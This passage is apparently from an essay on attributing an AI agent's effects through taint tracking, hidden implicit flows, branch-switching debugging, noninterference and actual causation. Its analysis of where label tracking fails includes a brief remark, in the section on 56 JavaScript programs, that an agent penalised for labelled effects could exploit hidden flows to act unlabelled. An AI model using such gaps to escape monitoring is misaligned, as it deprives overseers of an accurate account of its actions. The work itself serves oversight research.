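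So the rule overcounts. It labels things that do not depend on the agent, like Dana's complaints, and things that depend on the agent in ways few people would care about. Better analysis could reduce the first kind, but reducing the second requires deciding what the list is for.

### Passing on fewer labels

Hough and Bell's tool, Conflux, applies a condition's label only when three requirements are met:

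1. **The branch must follow from an equality.** If the test `c = '+'` succeeds, we know exactly what `c` was. If `score < 50` succeeds, we know only a range. Conflux passes on the label in the first case and not in the second. A yes-or-no value counts as an equality whichever way it goes, since each answer corresponds to a single value.
2. **The statement must be reachable only through that branch.** Hough and Bell call the set of such statements the branch's binding scope. In the plus-sign function, writing the space is in the binding scope, but the code that handles later characters is not, because the program can get there without ever meeting a plus sign.
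3. **Other passes through a loop must not offer another way to the same result.** A statement is stable relative to a loop if it uses the same values on every pass. Conflux drops the label when the condition changes from pass to pass but the assignment doesn't. In the percent-sign function, moving `i` forward by two is the same step every time, so `i` stays unlabelled. Each decoded character goes to a new position, so it keeps its label.

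Hough and Bell compared Conflux with three other policies on 48 tests. Each test ran a function that encodes or decodes text, taken from a widely used Java library. They gave every input character its own label and compared the labels on the output with the correct ones. The F1 score, which they used to summarise accuracy, falls with both missing and superfluous labels:

$$F_1 = \frac{TP}{TP + 0.5\,(FP + FN)}$$

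TP is the number of correct labels, FP the number of extra labels and FN the number of missing labels. The experiments first used inputs of eight characters or equivalent units, then longer inputs of up to 1,024.

| Policy | Tests with the best F1 score (ties included) | Tests with superfluous labels | Tests where F1 held steady as inputs grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit flows only | 23 | 0 | 48 |
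| Every condition, standard scope | 3 | 45 | 3 |
| Equality checks only, standard scope | 21 | 28 | 20 |
| Conflux | 43 | 2 | 46 |

Under the standard rule, the F1 score fell to zero in 45 of the 48 tests as the inputs grew. An agent that works through long queues for hours seems closer to the 1,024-unit case than to the eight-unit one.

These results favour Conflux partly because the test functions turn each character into an equivalent form, which is the kind of relationship Conflux's rules are designed to find. Hough and Bell chose these functions because they needed cases where the right answer was clear. They also tried to find which part of the input was responsible for each of five real bugs. Tracking explicit flows alone marked one character across all five inputs, and the standard rule marked nearly everything. Conflux marked less than the policy that uses equality checks with the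 standard scope, and usually included the relevant part. For a bug in a database program, Hough and Bell could not say whether the smaller selection was any more helpful.

They did not test Conflux on agents' decisions, but its rules settle some cases. Take the clean-up script from earlier, which deletes each of 500 customer records if the agent says no:

```
for i := 1 to 500
    if not keep[i] then
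        deleted[i] := true
        count := count + 1
```

The assignment to `deleted[i]` goes to a different place on each pass, so each deletion gets the label of the agent's answer. Adding 1 to `count` is the same step every time, so `count` stays unlabelled. Conflux would therefore leave the number of deleted records off the list, even though it depends entirely on the agent.

The binding scope causes a worse omission. Suppose the company lets either the agent or a manager approve a release, with the line `if agent_ok or manager_ok then live := build`. The program can reach the release through either approval, so the release is in neither approval's binding scope. If the agent approves and the manager doesn't, the release happens only because of the agent, but it gets no agent label, whereas the standard rule would give it one.

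In 2010, Bao and colleagues introduced the policy of using equality checks alone, which they called strict control dependence. It does not track threshold checks. In Hough and Bell's tests, it missed 132 labels, 102 of them in functions that decide whether to encode a character, typically by checking whether it falls in some range. If a company asked its agent for a risk score and released anything below 50, the policy would drop the agent's label from every release. It would keep the label if the company asked for a yes or no instead.

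DTA++, by Kang and colleagues, is more selective. As Hough and Bell describe it, the tool analyses a recorded run to find paths that only one input value could have led to, and passes labels along those paths. This suits a program that converts one character into another, but it suits language-model agents less well because they answer in ordinary language. If a script accepts "yes", "approved" and "go ahead" as approval, different outputs lead to the same branch, so DTA++ would presumably drop the label.

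After their tool flagged almost every setting as a cause, Attariyan and Flinn kept the labels from conditions but gave them less weight than labels from copied data. The resulting ranking helps an engineer decide where to look first. King and colleagues suggest a similar order for reporting alarms, with explicit flows first, then ordinary conditionals, then exceptions. Under either scheme, the release the agent approved would rank below the note it wrote, which is the wrong order for a company worried about releases.

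The remaining proposals measure how much information a branch can convey. A condition with *k* possible outcomes conveys at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no condition conveys at most one bit. Hough and Bell mention SpanDex, by Cox and colleagues, which estimates how much an Android program's branches reveal about a user's password. SpanDex uses this estimate to decide whether to pass on the label. McCamant and Ernst measure the maximum amount of secret information that could reach a program's output by treating the program as a network of channels with limited capacity.

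These measures make sense for passwords, where one bit reveals very little. Hough and Bell doubt that conveying little information is what makes a label superfluous. They note that `y := x % 2` conveys only whether `x` is odd or even, yet everyone expects `y` to get the label. The mismatch between the amount of information conveyed and the need for a label is larger for an agent's effects. The condition on `hold` conveys at most one bit, but 4,000 emails were sent because of it. The clean-up script's conditions can convey up to 500 bits, even if all the records it deletes are empty duplicates. A tracker that ignored small flows would drop the emails from the list but keep the deleted duplicates.

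## Hidden implicit flows: effects of code that did not run

When the agent approves a release, the run-time rule labels the release. When the agent refuses, the rule labels nothing. Denning and Denning give a two-line program that shows what goes wrong:

```
y := 1
if x = 0 then y := 0
```

Here `x` is either 0 or 1. If `x` is 0, the second line sets `y` to 0. If `x` is 1, the program skips that assignment and `y` stays at 1. Either way `y` ends up equal to `x`, as Denning and Denning point out, so the program has in effect copied `x` into `y`.

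Suppose the agent supplies `x`. When `x` is 0, the assignment inside the branch runs, and the program-counter label puts the agent's label on `y`. When `x` is 1, the only assignment to `y` that runs is `y := 1`, which comes before the program tests `x`. `y` then has no label, although its value depends on the agent just as much as when `x` is 0.

An implicit flow is observable if it arises because a branch ran, and hidden if it arises because a branch did not run. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a script that sets a flag to true if the user's password is "topSecret", then sends the flag over the network. If the password matches, the flow from the password to the flag is observable. If it doesn't match, the flow is hidden. The flag stays false, and anyone who receives it learns that the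 password is not "topSecret".

Ignoring hidden flows has an odd consequence for a list of an agent's effects. Here are two ways to write the same release script:

```
live := old_build
if agent_ok then live := new_build
```

```
live := new_build
if not agent_ok then live := old_build
```

Both scripts leave the new build live if the agent approves and the old one if it refuses. The run-time rule puts the agent's label on `live` only when the agent approves in the first script, and only when it refuses in the second. Whether the release counts as the agent's doing therefore depends on which outcome the programmer wrote as the default.

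A skipped assignment is the closest thing in a program to an omission, because in both cases the outcome depends on something that didn't happen. But the similarity is limited. An agent that refuses a release at least leaves an answer in the log, while the agent that let the certificate expire never answered a question about it. An analyst can also read the code that a run skipped and see what it would have done, but there is no written list of everything the agent could have done before the certificate expired.

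### What a record of the run leaves out

Compare Denning and Denning's program with this one:

```
y := 1
if x = 0 then w := 0
```

If `x` is 1, both programs set `y` to 1, test `x` and finish. But `y` depends on `x` only in the first program. A tracker that works only from the executed steps gets the same record from both, so it has to label `y` in both cases or in neither.

Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, call this restriction "not look aside". A monitor satisfies it if the code in the untaken branch cannot affect the monitor's state after a conditional. A purely dynamic monitor also does not look ahead, so later code does not affect how it treats the current statement. They prove that no purely dynamic monitor can both catch every forbidden flow and accept, without modification, every program that passes a compile-time analysis by Hunt and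 Sands.

In Denning and Denning's program, the run-time rule catches the flow in one of the two possible runs. Two conditions in a row can hide it in both. Suppose one script records whether the agent has cleared a web page, and another decides whether to publish it:

```
publish := true
cleared := false
if agent_ok then cleared := true
if not cleared then publish := false
```

If the agent approves, `cleared` becomes true and gets the agent's label. The program then skips the last assignment, so `publish` stays true with no label. If the agent refuses, `cleared` stays false with no label. That leaves the last condition unlabelled, so `publish` becomes false with no label. The agent completely controls whether the page goes out, but `publish` never gets the agent's label.

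Russo and Sabelfeld describe an attack in which a malicious programmer uses a program of this form to copy a secret into a public variable. Their impossibility result also led them to find an error of this general kind in a published scheme for tracking labels. The same form can appear in a company's scripts without malice, because a default followed by two checks is an ordinary way to write an approval process.

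### Labelling what a skipped branch could have written

The obvious remedy is for the tracker to read the untaken branch too. When a conditional ends, the tracker adds the condition's label to every variable that either branch could have written. In Denning and Denning's program, `y` then gets the agent's label for both values of `x`, and the two release scripts give the same result.

This applies the compile-time rule, which always covered both branches, while the program runs. Russo and Sabelfeld call such monitors hybrid because they combine a record of the run with an analysis of the program's text. Their paper shows that a hybrid monitor can guarantee noninterference for runs that finish while accepting more programs than Hunt and Sands's analysis.

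The tracker has to work out what the skipped code could have written. This is easy for `y := 0` but much harder for a line like `delete(files[i])`, where the skipped branch would also have computed `i`. Unless the analysis can narrow down `i`, it has to assume that the line could have deleted any file on the list, so all of those files get the agent's label because they were not deleted.

For an agent that calls tools, the problem gets much worse. The software that carries out its calls contains something like this:

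```
if call = "send_email" then send_email(args)
if call = "renew_certificate" then renew_certificate(args)
if call = "run_command" then run_command(args)
```

The missing renewal corresponds to a skipped branch, but so does every other tool that the agent didn't call at each step. An agent with 20 tools that makes 100 calls skips 1,900 branches. The hybrid rule would put the agent's label on everything that any of the tools could have written, and `run_command` could have written almost any file on the machine. The resulting list would include the outage only because it would include nearly everything the agent had permission to change.

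An agent's skipped branches don't specify what it omitted. An analyst can read a skipped `y := 0` and know what it would have done, but a skipped `send_email(args)` shows only that the agent could have sent an email. The agent would have had to compose the email first, so the analyst would have to guess its contents.

### Stopping the run instead

Some security researchers avoided analysing untaken code by stopping the run in which the branch does execute.

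Austin and Flanagan (2009), in *Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis*, proposed a run-time check for implicit flows that needs no approximate analysis of the program's text. The check uses the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, under which a monitor halts the program when a branch with a labelled condition tries to write to an unlabelled variable. In Denning and Denning's program, the run with `x` equal to 0 halts at `y := 0`, and the run with `x` equal to 1 finishes with `y` unlabelled. The missing label no longer matters much, because every run that finishes leaves the same value in `y`. Someone who notices that a run halted can still work out `x`, but this version of noninterference allows that leak because it covers only runs that finish.

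As Bichhawat, Rajani and colleagues note, the rule halts a program even if nothing ever uses the variable again. *Permissive Dynamic Information Flow Analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) relaxes it with a third label, "partially leaked", for a value that has been affected by a labelled condition but might have had no label in a different run. Under this permissive-upgrade rule, the program may store such a value and halts only if it later uses the value in a sensitive operation, such as testing it in a condition.

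Austin and Flanagan compare the rules on a function that, like the publishing script, passes its input through two conditions:

```
y := true
z := true
if x then y := false
if y then z := false
return z
```

The function returns the value of `x`. If `x` is false, all the rules let it finish and return false without a label. If `x` is true, they differ:

| Rule | After the first condition | After the second condition |
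|---|---|---|
| Run-time rule | `y` is false and labelled | `z` is true and unlabelled, so the rule misses the flow |
| No-sensitive-upgrade | The program halts | |
| Permissive-upgrade | `y` is false and partially leaked | The program halts when it tests `y` |

Another of their functions sets `y` back to true straight after the first condition and returns it. The result is true whatever `x` was, so nothing leaks. The no-sensitive-upgrade rule still halts this function when `x` is true, while the permissive rule lets it finish. Austin and Flanagan prove that any run that finishes under the no-sensitive-upgrade rule also finishes under the permissive rule.

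Neither rule helps much in listing an agent's effects. If `live` had no agent label yet, the no-sensitive-upgrade rule would halt the first release script whenever the agent approved. A password checker can reasonably block a run to protect a secret, but a company that wants to know what its agent's approvals do needs them to go through.

Austin and Flanagan offer a more useful way to avoid these halts. They add upgrade annotations to the program, which put the label on a variable whichever branch ran. With an annotation on `y` after the conditional, Denning and Denning's program would give `y` the agent's label for both values of `x`. Programmers don't have to write the annotations themselves, because a modified monitor inserts one wherever the permissive rule would halt, then continues. A program has a finite number of places for annotations, so the monitor eventually stops inserting them,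 but it gives no guarantee until then.

In this way, a tracker can use runs that took a branch to determine what the branch would have written in a run that skipped it. A company whose agent has approved hundreds of releases could use those runs to label the results of a refusal. But this doesn't work for a branch that no run has ever taken, such as renewing a certificate when the agent has never renewed one.

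### Hidden flows in 56 JavaScript programs

Staicu and colleagues used the permissive rule and its annotations to measure how much hidden flows matter in practice. They studied 56 JavaScript programs with known security problems. Most were server modules that let an outsider inject commands, stall the server or read leftover memory. Ten were browser scripts that identify visitors or work out which sites they have visited. They ran each program on a set of tests until it needed no more annotations, then counted a hidden flow whenever an annotation labelled a previously unlabelled variable.

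Explicit flows appeared in all but one of the programs, and hidden flows in only five. Staicu and colleagues then checked which flows a tracker had to follow to detect each security problem. Explicit flows were enough for all server modules, but some browser scripts also required tracking observable implicit flows. None of the programs required tracking hidden flows. Doing so produced extra reports in only one program, and those were false alarms.

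To measure label creep, the researchers took the share of all assignments that stored a labelled value. On average, this share was 45.4% lower for a tracker that followed only explicit flows than for one that also followed observable implicit flows. Leaving out hidden flows lowered it by only another 0.3%. (The paper's summary says that implicit flows increase label creep by over 40%. If one starts from the lower figure, as "increase" suggests, a gap of 45.4% is an increase of roughly 83%.)

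On these figures, a security engineer could reasonably ignore hidden flows when looking for vulnerabilities, but the figures don't justify ignoring them when listing an agent's effects. A tracker needs only one route from the source to a sink to detect a vulnerability, so if an explicit flow reveals the problem, the hidden flows it missed don't matter. A list of effects is supposed to include every sink the source reaches, and it would be missing those that only hidden flows reach.

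Staicu and colleagues also judge alarms by a standard that suits finding injected code but not tracking an agent's effects. In one of their examples, a labelled condition decides whether a program calls eval, a function that executes text as code, but the text itself is a constant. They would treat an alarm here as false because an attacker "can only control whether the call to eval happens". But when the agent removed the hold on the price-rise letter, it also controlled only whether a call happened, and 4,000 customers got the email as a result.

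The rarity of hidden flows may not carry over to AI agents either. The method finds a hidden flow only if some test took the other branch, and the tests covered both sides of every relevant condition in just 54% of the programs. Earlier researchers had already found the security problems in these programs, and problems that depend on hidden flows might be less likely to be found. The paper doesn't claim that its sample is representative. An agent that reviews requests could also produce hidden flows routinely, because every refusal is a hidden flow if the default is to do nothing.

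The finding about label creep is more encouraging, because it suggests that once a tracker follows observable flows, following hidden ones too adds little label creep. This might hold for an agent that gives yes-or-no answers to a few fixed scripts, because past runs would show what each answer does, but it almost certainly wouldn't for an agent with a general tool like `run_command`.

Staicu and colleagues suspect that attackers facing strong controls will turn to more sophisticated methods, possibly including hidden flows. An agent penalised for labelled effects could also exploit hidden flows, because when it gives approval under the second release script, new software goes live without a label.

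### A missing flag in gzip

Programmers looking for bugs can't ignore skipped code so easily, because many bugs are failures to do something. A backward slice, one of their standard tools, shows what influenced a chosen value. As Tip explains in *A Survey of Program Slicing Techniques* (1994), a dynamic slice includes only the dependences that occurred in one run, so it misses the effects of skipped code, just as the run-time rule does.

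In 2007, Zhang, Tallam and colleagues, in *Towards Locating Execution Omission Errors*, studied failures that happen because a program skips statements it should have run. Their main example comes from gzip, a program that compresses files. In simplified form, the code is:

```
1   save_name := no_name        (should be: not no_name)
2   flags := 0
3   out[n] := DEFLATED; n := n + 1
4   if save_name then
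5       flags := ORIG_NAME
6   out[n] := flags; n := n + 1
7   if save_name then
8       out[n] := next character of the name; n := n + 1
9   print out[i]
10  print out[i+1]
```

The mistake on line 1 makes `save_name` false, so the program skips line 5. Line 9 correctly prints `DEFLATED`, but line 10 prints 0 instead of `ORIG_NAME`.

Suppose a programmer traces the wrong 0 backwards. Line 10 printed what line 6 stored, and line 6 used the value from line 2. Line 3 is also involved because it moved the position `n`. The dynamic slice therefore contains lines 2, 3, 6 and 10. It doesn't contain line 1, where the mistake is, because line 1 affected the output only by causing the program to skip line 5.

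An older method called relevant slicing adds links for code that might have run. It says that the use of a variable potentially depends on a condition if:

1. the program tested the condition before it reached the use;
2. the use is not control dependent on the condition;
3. the value that reached the use comes from a write before the condition; and
4. a different write could have reached the use if the condition had gone the other way.

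The third requirement excludes cases where the program overwrites the variable after the condition anyway. In gzip, the use of `flags` on line 6 meets all four requirements for the condition on line 4, so relevant slicing links the two lines and the slice now reaches the mistake. A later use of `y` in Denning and Denning's program would also meet all four when `x` is 1.

The analysis overestimates what line 8 could have written. If line 8 had run, it would have written to positions in `out` after the two that lines 9 and 10 print. But the analysis can't determine which position `n` refers to, so it also links line 7 to lines 9 and 10, although neither depends on line 7. Each false link also brings in line 7's own dependencies, so the errors accumulate.

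Zhang and colleagues test whether a condition that could affect a use actually does. They run the program again on the same input, force the condition to go the other way, and check whether this affects the use. Forcing line 4 to be true changes the value that line 6 stores, so line 6 implicitly depends on line 4. Forcing line 7 to be true doesn't affect line 10, so they leave out that dependence. They also drop line 3, because its output was correct. The final slice, lines 1, 2, 4, 6 and 10, includes the mistake and shows how it led to the wrong output.

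It isn't always obvious which step of the new run corresponds to the use in the old one, because the forced branch might start a loop or recursion that runs the same line several times. Zhang and colleagues therefore match larger units first, such as whole loops, and then match the steps inside them. If the use has no counterpart in the new run, they count it as dependent.

Their formal definition also counts a use as dependent if the forced branch supplies its value, even when the value is unchanged. For example, if the skipped assignment in Denning and Denning's program were `y := 1`, a later use of `y` would still count as dependent on the condition. Someone listing an agent's effects would do better to compare the values. That would exclude Dana's complaints, since they go to Dana however the agent sorts them.

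### Nine errors

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on nine errors in four Unix programs, most of them errors that other researchers had planted. Zhang's team had discarded every error that ordinary dynamic slices caught, so those slices missed all nine. The slice sizes below count executed steps, so a statement that runs 100 times can count 100 times. K stands for thousands.

| Program | Dynamic slice | Relevant slice | Reruns needed | Distinct statements in the final slice |
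|---|---|---|---|---|
| flex, error 1 | 83K | 88K | 5 | 17 |
| flex, error 2 | 27K | 157K | 4 | 7 |
| flex, error 3 | 6.8K | 103K | 1 | 4 |
| flex, error 4 | 29K | 265K | 6 | 8 |
| flex, error 5 | 873 | 915 | 2 | 10 |
| grep | 3K | 32K | 313 | 103 |
| gzip | 9 | 618 | 1 | 5 |
| sed, error 1 | 118K | 392K | 36 | 25 |
| sed, error 2 | 3.8K | 5K | 115 | 26 |

The relevant slices included all nine errors, but some were far larger than the dynamic slices. For gzip, the relevant slice had 618 steps and the dynamic slice had 9. Switching branches also found every error, with much smaller final slices. Six of the nine errors needed no more than six reruns.

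However, the search relies on a programmer to say which steps look harmless, and the researchers supplied as many as 15 such answers per error. They had first traced each error by hand to make the experiment less subjective, so they already knew the right answers. A programmer who didn't know where the bug was might give worse answers and need more reruns.

Tracking an agent's effects should take fewer reruns per question than debugging. Someone debugging starts with a wrong output and has to find which of many conditions was responsible. Someone tracking an agent already knows which conditions used its answers. They could reverse one of these conditions, let the program finish in a copy of the system that can't send real emails, and compare all the files at once. This would take one rerun for each yes-or-no decision. It would also give the same answer for both release scripts, because the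 comparison doesn't depend on which outcome was the default.

### When switching one branch fails

The idea of switching branches comes from an earlier debugging study, *Locating Faults Through Automated Predicate Switching* (Zhang, Gupta and Gupta, 2006). The study searched for a single switch that would make a faulty program produce the right output or stop crashing, and found one for 15 of 20 faults. In two of the five failures, the mistake was in calculating a value, not in choosing which statements to run. The other three faults were too complex for any single switch to correct.

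The study says that switching a single branch may not be enough, because sometimes several conditions have to change together and sometimes the program lacks the necessary code. If the code is missing, switching existing branches is very unlikely to produce the right result. An agent's omissions often resemble this second case, because even if someone forced the `run_command` branch to run, there would be no command for it to carry out.

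A switch can also make a loop run forever. If a loop runs until `i` equals 1,000 and someone forces it to continue at that point, `i` goes on to 1,001 and never equals 1,000 again. The 2007 method sets a timer and assumes there is no dependence if the timer runs out. Tracking an agent's effects this way could miss a real one because the rerun took too long.

Even when the rerun finishes, it may show something that could never happen. Zhang and colleagues give an example of this, which we can adapt to an agent that scores requests for risk:

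```
if score > 10 then route := "manual"
if score < 5 then route := "automatic"
```

Suppose the agent gives a score of 15. Forcing the second condition to be true makes both assignments happen, although no score is both above 10 and below 5. Zhang and colleagues reply that one of the conditions might be the bug, so a run that is impossible in the faulty program might be possible in the corrected one. This is a fair reply for debugging, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what an agent did in a program that works as intended.

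The method can miss real dependences as well:

```
route := "automatic"
if score > 10 then
    if score > 100 then
        route := "manual"
```

Suppose the agent gives a score of 5. If we force the first condition to be true, the program then checks the second, which is false because the score is still 5. The route doesn't change, so the test finds no dependence, even though a score of 150 would have sent the request to a person.

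Zhang and colleagues didn't encounter this problem in the nine errors they studied. They note that changing the value instead of the branch could avoid it but would take much more work, since a number has many possible values and a condition has only two outcomes.

For an agent, changing the score seems the more natural test, because the agent chose a score, not a branch. It also rules out the impossible run in the previous example, since the program tests both conditions against the same number. But the result depends on which new score someone chooses. If they replace the 5 with 50, the request still takes the automatic route, and the agent's answer appears to have made no difference. If they replace it with 150, the request goes to a person.

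## Comparing the run with what would otherwise have happened

Whether the agent's risk score made a difference depends on which other score we compare it with. Security researchers have a definition that avoids this choice by covering every possible input.

### Noninterference

Volpano and colleagues used a form of noninterference to state what their compile-time rule guarantees. The general definition of noninterference applies to any system that takes inputs from several parties and sends outputs back. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) credits this definition to Goguen and Meseguer.

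Split the parties into two groups, H and L. Let *i* be a sequence of inputs and *q(i)* the sequence of outputs that the system *q* produces from it. Write ⌊*i*↓L⌋ for what remains of a sequence after we delete H's part. H does not interfere with L if, for every two input sequences,

$$\lfloor i_1 \downarrow L \rfloor = \lfloor i_2 \downarrow L \rfloor \ \text{ implies } \ \lfloor q(i_1) \downarrow L \rfloor = \lfloor q(i_2) \downarrow L \rfloor$$

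In words, if two runs differ only in H's inputs, L observes the same outputs in both. For systems that involve chance, the outputs on the right become probability distributions over outputs.

To apply this to an agent, let H be the agent, with its answers and tool calls as inputs, and let L be everyone else. L's inputs are the test results and the manager's decisions, and L's outputs are the live website and the customers' inboxes. The release script fails the definition because two runs that both pass the tests and differ only in the agent's answer can put different builds on the website.

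### The same relation as cause and effect

Tschantz and colleagues wanted to find out whether a company like Google uses what it learns about website visitors to choose which adverts to show them. They couldn't see the company's code, so they turned the question into one about causes.

They use Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which a model has an equation for each variable, as in Halpern and Hitchcock's models. *M*[*X* := *x*] is the model we get by replacing the equation for *X* with the constant *x* and leaving the other equations alone. *X* has an effect on *Y* given *Z* := *z* if there are two values *x*₁ and *x*₂ such that *Y* has different probability distributions in

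$$M[X := x_1][Z := z] \quad \text{and} \quad M[X := x_2][Z := z]$$

Their theorem is that H interferes with L exactly when, for some sequence ℓ of L's inputs, H's inputs affect L's outputs given that L's inputs are ℓ.

The proof uses a causal model of the system, with a variable for each party's input and for L's output at each moment. If H interferes with L, two input sequences share the same inputs for L, called ℓ, but give L different outputs. If we hold L's inputs at ℓ and change H's inputs from their values in one sequence to their values in the other, L's outputs change, so H's inputs have an effect in Pearl's sense. The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

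Labels therefore approximate a causal relation. Volpano and colleagues in effect proved that the agent does not influence variables without its label, but a variable with the label may or may not depend on the agent.

The theorem requires an effect for only *some* sequence of L's inputs, so a list of one run's effects based on it could include too much. This week Dana is on duty for both kinds of complaint, so the agent's sorting has no effect on who gets them. But if the rota is one of L's inputs, the agent still interferes with the assignments, because its sorting would affect them under another rota. To list the effects of a particular run, we should hold L's inputs at the values they had in that run.

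### Testing for an effect

If the relation is causal, an experiment can test for it directly, without any labels.

However, watching a system from outside is never enough for certainty. If the agent approves a release and the release goes out, an observer can't distinguish the company's system from one that releases every build whatever the agent answers. Tschantz and colleagues prove that if a method that looks only at inputs and outputs ever reports interference, it will report it for some system that has none. Likewise, if such a method ever reports noninterference, it will report it for some system that does have interference, provided that H has at least two possible inputs and L at least two possible outputs. Choosing the inputs doesn't help, because the analyst can't return the system to its starting state and try others.

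A company that runs its own scripts can often get around this by rerunning them with a different answer from the agent, much as other reruns switch a branch. If the scripts are deterministic, any difference between the results is an effect of the answer.

The comparison is harder when it involves people and outside services, since nobody can restore a manager to her state on Monday morning. Tschantz and colleagues suggest using the methods of a drug trial. In their example, a scientist wants to know whether a drug kills mice. Each mouse is one of four types: it will live either way, die either way, die only if treated, or live only if treated. She can't see which type a mouse is, and she can't both treat it and leave it untreated. But if she gives the drug to randomly chosen mice in a large group, and those mice die while the others live, she very probably didn't just happen to pick mice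 that were going to die anyway.

Random assignment could measure an effect that labels can't track, such as a manager cancelling contracts after reading the agent's summaries. Suppose the company has ten suppliers. It picks five at random and gives the manager the agent's summary of each, and for the other five it gives her only the raw figures. She cancels the contracts of exactly the five with summaries. If the summaries made no difference, she would have cancelled those five anyway, and the company happened to pick the same five. There are 252 ways to choose five suppliers from ten, so the chance of that is 1 in 252, or about 0.4%. The result is good evidence that at least one cancellation depended on a summary, though it doesn't show which.

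The comparison also doesn't show how the influence travelled. Tschantz and colleagues point out that when Google's adverts change, Google may have passed the visitor's information to an advertiser, who then changed its instructions to Google. Likewise, the manager's assistant might have read the summaries and advised her. Someone listing the agent's effects doesn't need to know the route, because the cancellation belongs on the list either way.

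*Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) runs experiments that randomise whether to intervene during an AI agent's run, for example by reviewing its proposal to cancel an order. This measures the effect of the reviews, not of the agent, but a company could randomise an agent's approvals in the same way if it were willing to overrule some of them.

When rerunning and randomising are both impossible, a learned model can predict the alternative run. *Look Back* (2026) trains such models to separate the effects of an agent's actions from luck. The method introduces no bias if the predictions are exact. Otherwise, the model's error sets an upper bound on the bias.

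### Some other action, or this particular one

An experiment needs something to compare the actual run with. Let *Y*(*a*) be the outcome if the agent does *a* while everything outside its control stays as it was, and let *a\** be what it actually did. Two different claims are easy to confuse:

- Some other action would have changed the outcome: there is an *a* with *Y*(*a*) ≠ *Y*(*a\**).
- This particular other action would have changed the outcome: *Y*(*b*) ≠ *Y*(*a\**), where *b* is an action that someone has named.

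Pearl's definition of an effect matches the claim that some other action would have changed the result. It requires two values of *X* that lead to different results. The actual result can't equal both, so at least one of those values would have changed it. The theorem about noninterference is therefore about what the agent could have changed.

If an agent has `run_command`, a list of what it could have affected would cover almost everything, including every customer record it could have deleted. That list would help someone decide what permissions the agent should have, but not work out what the agent did.

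The claim about a particular action gives a shorter list, but it needs a baseline. The outage is an effect of the agent if we compare the week of the missed renewal with one in which the agent renews the certificate, but not if we compare it with one in which the agent does nothing. Experiments can't settle which comparison to make, because both results are correct.

Recent definitions tend to make the alternative explicit. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a person suffers harm from an action *a* relative to another action *a′*, where *a* is the better of the two on average, if that person does worse under *a* than under *a′*. In state *x*, the rate of harm is

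$$HR(x; a, a') = \Pr\big(Y(a) - Y(a') < 0 \mid X = x\big)$$

An action has no harm rate by itself in this scheme, only one relative to another action.

Researchers can also try several alternatives. *MAGIC* (2026) measures one agent's influence on its teammates by replacing its action with several others, keeping the situation and the teammates' current actions fixed, and comparing what the teammates would do next. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) traces the losses of automated financial agents (deterministic procedures, not language models) using a list of seven alternatives for each step. It notes that adding a better alternative to the list would increase the step's measured effect. This is a serious limitation for omissions, because the outage looks unavoidable if the list doesn't include "renew the certificate".

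### Two approvals, either of which is enough

The simple comparison can miss an effect even when the alternative is sensible. Take the line `if agent_ok or manager_ok then live := build`, which releases a build if either the agent or a manager approves, and suppose both approve. If either had refused, the other's approval would still have released the build. So the release depends counterfactually on neither approval, although it needed at least one of them, and the simple comparison leaves it off both the agent's and the manager's lists of effects.

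Labels do better in this case, because the condition combines both approvals, so the run-time rule gives `live` both labels. The case also shows that we can't measure a run's effects by adding up the effects of its steps, since changing either approval alone does nothing but changing both stops the release. *Knowing When to Intervene* warns more generally that the effect of a whole policy of interventions need not follow from the effects of single ones.

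Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, deal with redundant causes by testing for dependence under altered circumstances. Write [*A* ← *a*]φ for "φ would be true if *A* were set to *a*". In the version that they call preliminary, though very close to their final one, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

1. AC1: *X* = *x* and φ are both true in the actual situation.
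2. AC2: We can divide the model's variables into two groups, *Z* (which includes *X*) and *W*, and find other values *x′* and *w′*, such that
   - (a) [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w′*] makes φ false; and
   - (b) [*X* ← *x*, *W′* ← *w′*, *Z′* ← *z\**] keeps φ true for every subset *W′* of *W* and every subset *Z′* of *Z*, where *z\** stands for the actual values.
3. AC3: No smaller part of *X* meets the other two conditions.

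Condition AC2(a) lets us change the surroundings to reveal a hidden dependence, and AC2(b) limits those changes so that we don't create a dependence that wasn't there.

To test whether the agent's approval is a cause of the release, we put `agent_ok` and `live` in *Z* and `manager_ok` in *W*, and suppose that the manager refuses. If the agent also refuses, there is no release, so AC2(a) holds. If the agent approves, the release goes out whether or not the manager approves, so AC2(b) holds. AC1 and AC3 clearly hold. The agent's approval is therefore a cause of the release, and by the same reasoning so is the manager's. Halpern and Pearl reach the same verdict about two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, when either match alone would have burned it down.

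To see what AC2(b) excludes, return to the price that the agent corrects just before a scheduled update, but suppose the update now finds the price already right and does nothing. The model is:

```
update_acts := update_scheduled and not agent_corrects
price_right := agent_corrects or update_acts
```

The agent's correction is a cause of the correct price, because if we remove it and keep the update inactive, as it actually was, the price stays wrong. The existence of the scheduled update is not a cause, because the price depends on the schedule only if we remove the agent's correction. With the correction removed, AC2(b) requires the price to be right even when the update is kept inactive, but the price is wrong.

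This verdict depends on the model. If we drop `update_acts` and write `price_right := agent_corrects or update_scheduled`, the schedule becomes a cause, just like the second arsonist's match. Halpern and Pearl accept that two models of one story can disagree, and say that people should then argue about which model is better. Here the richer model is clearly better, but using it requires a log that shows whether the update changed anything.

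*AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing groups of agents after something has gone wrong, instead uses a standard from law, the NESS test. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each approval counts as a cause, because each was sufficient by itself, given that the script was running.

Some researchers also divide up the responsibility. Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, look for a set *X* of actions that someone would have to change to prevent the outcome. Agent *i*'s degree of responsibility is

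$$\frac{m_i}{|X|}$$

where *m*ᵢ is the number of agent *i*'s actions in the set that belong to an actual cause, and we take the largest value over all suitable sets. Their definition of a cause differs from Halpern and Pearl's by taking account of what each agent knew when it acted. If the agent and the manager decide without seeing each other's answers, preventing the release means changing two actions, so each has a degree of 1/2. With ten approvers it would be 1/10, which seems a lenient verdict on ten people who all approved without reading the request.

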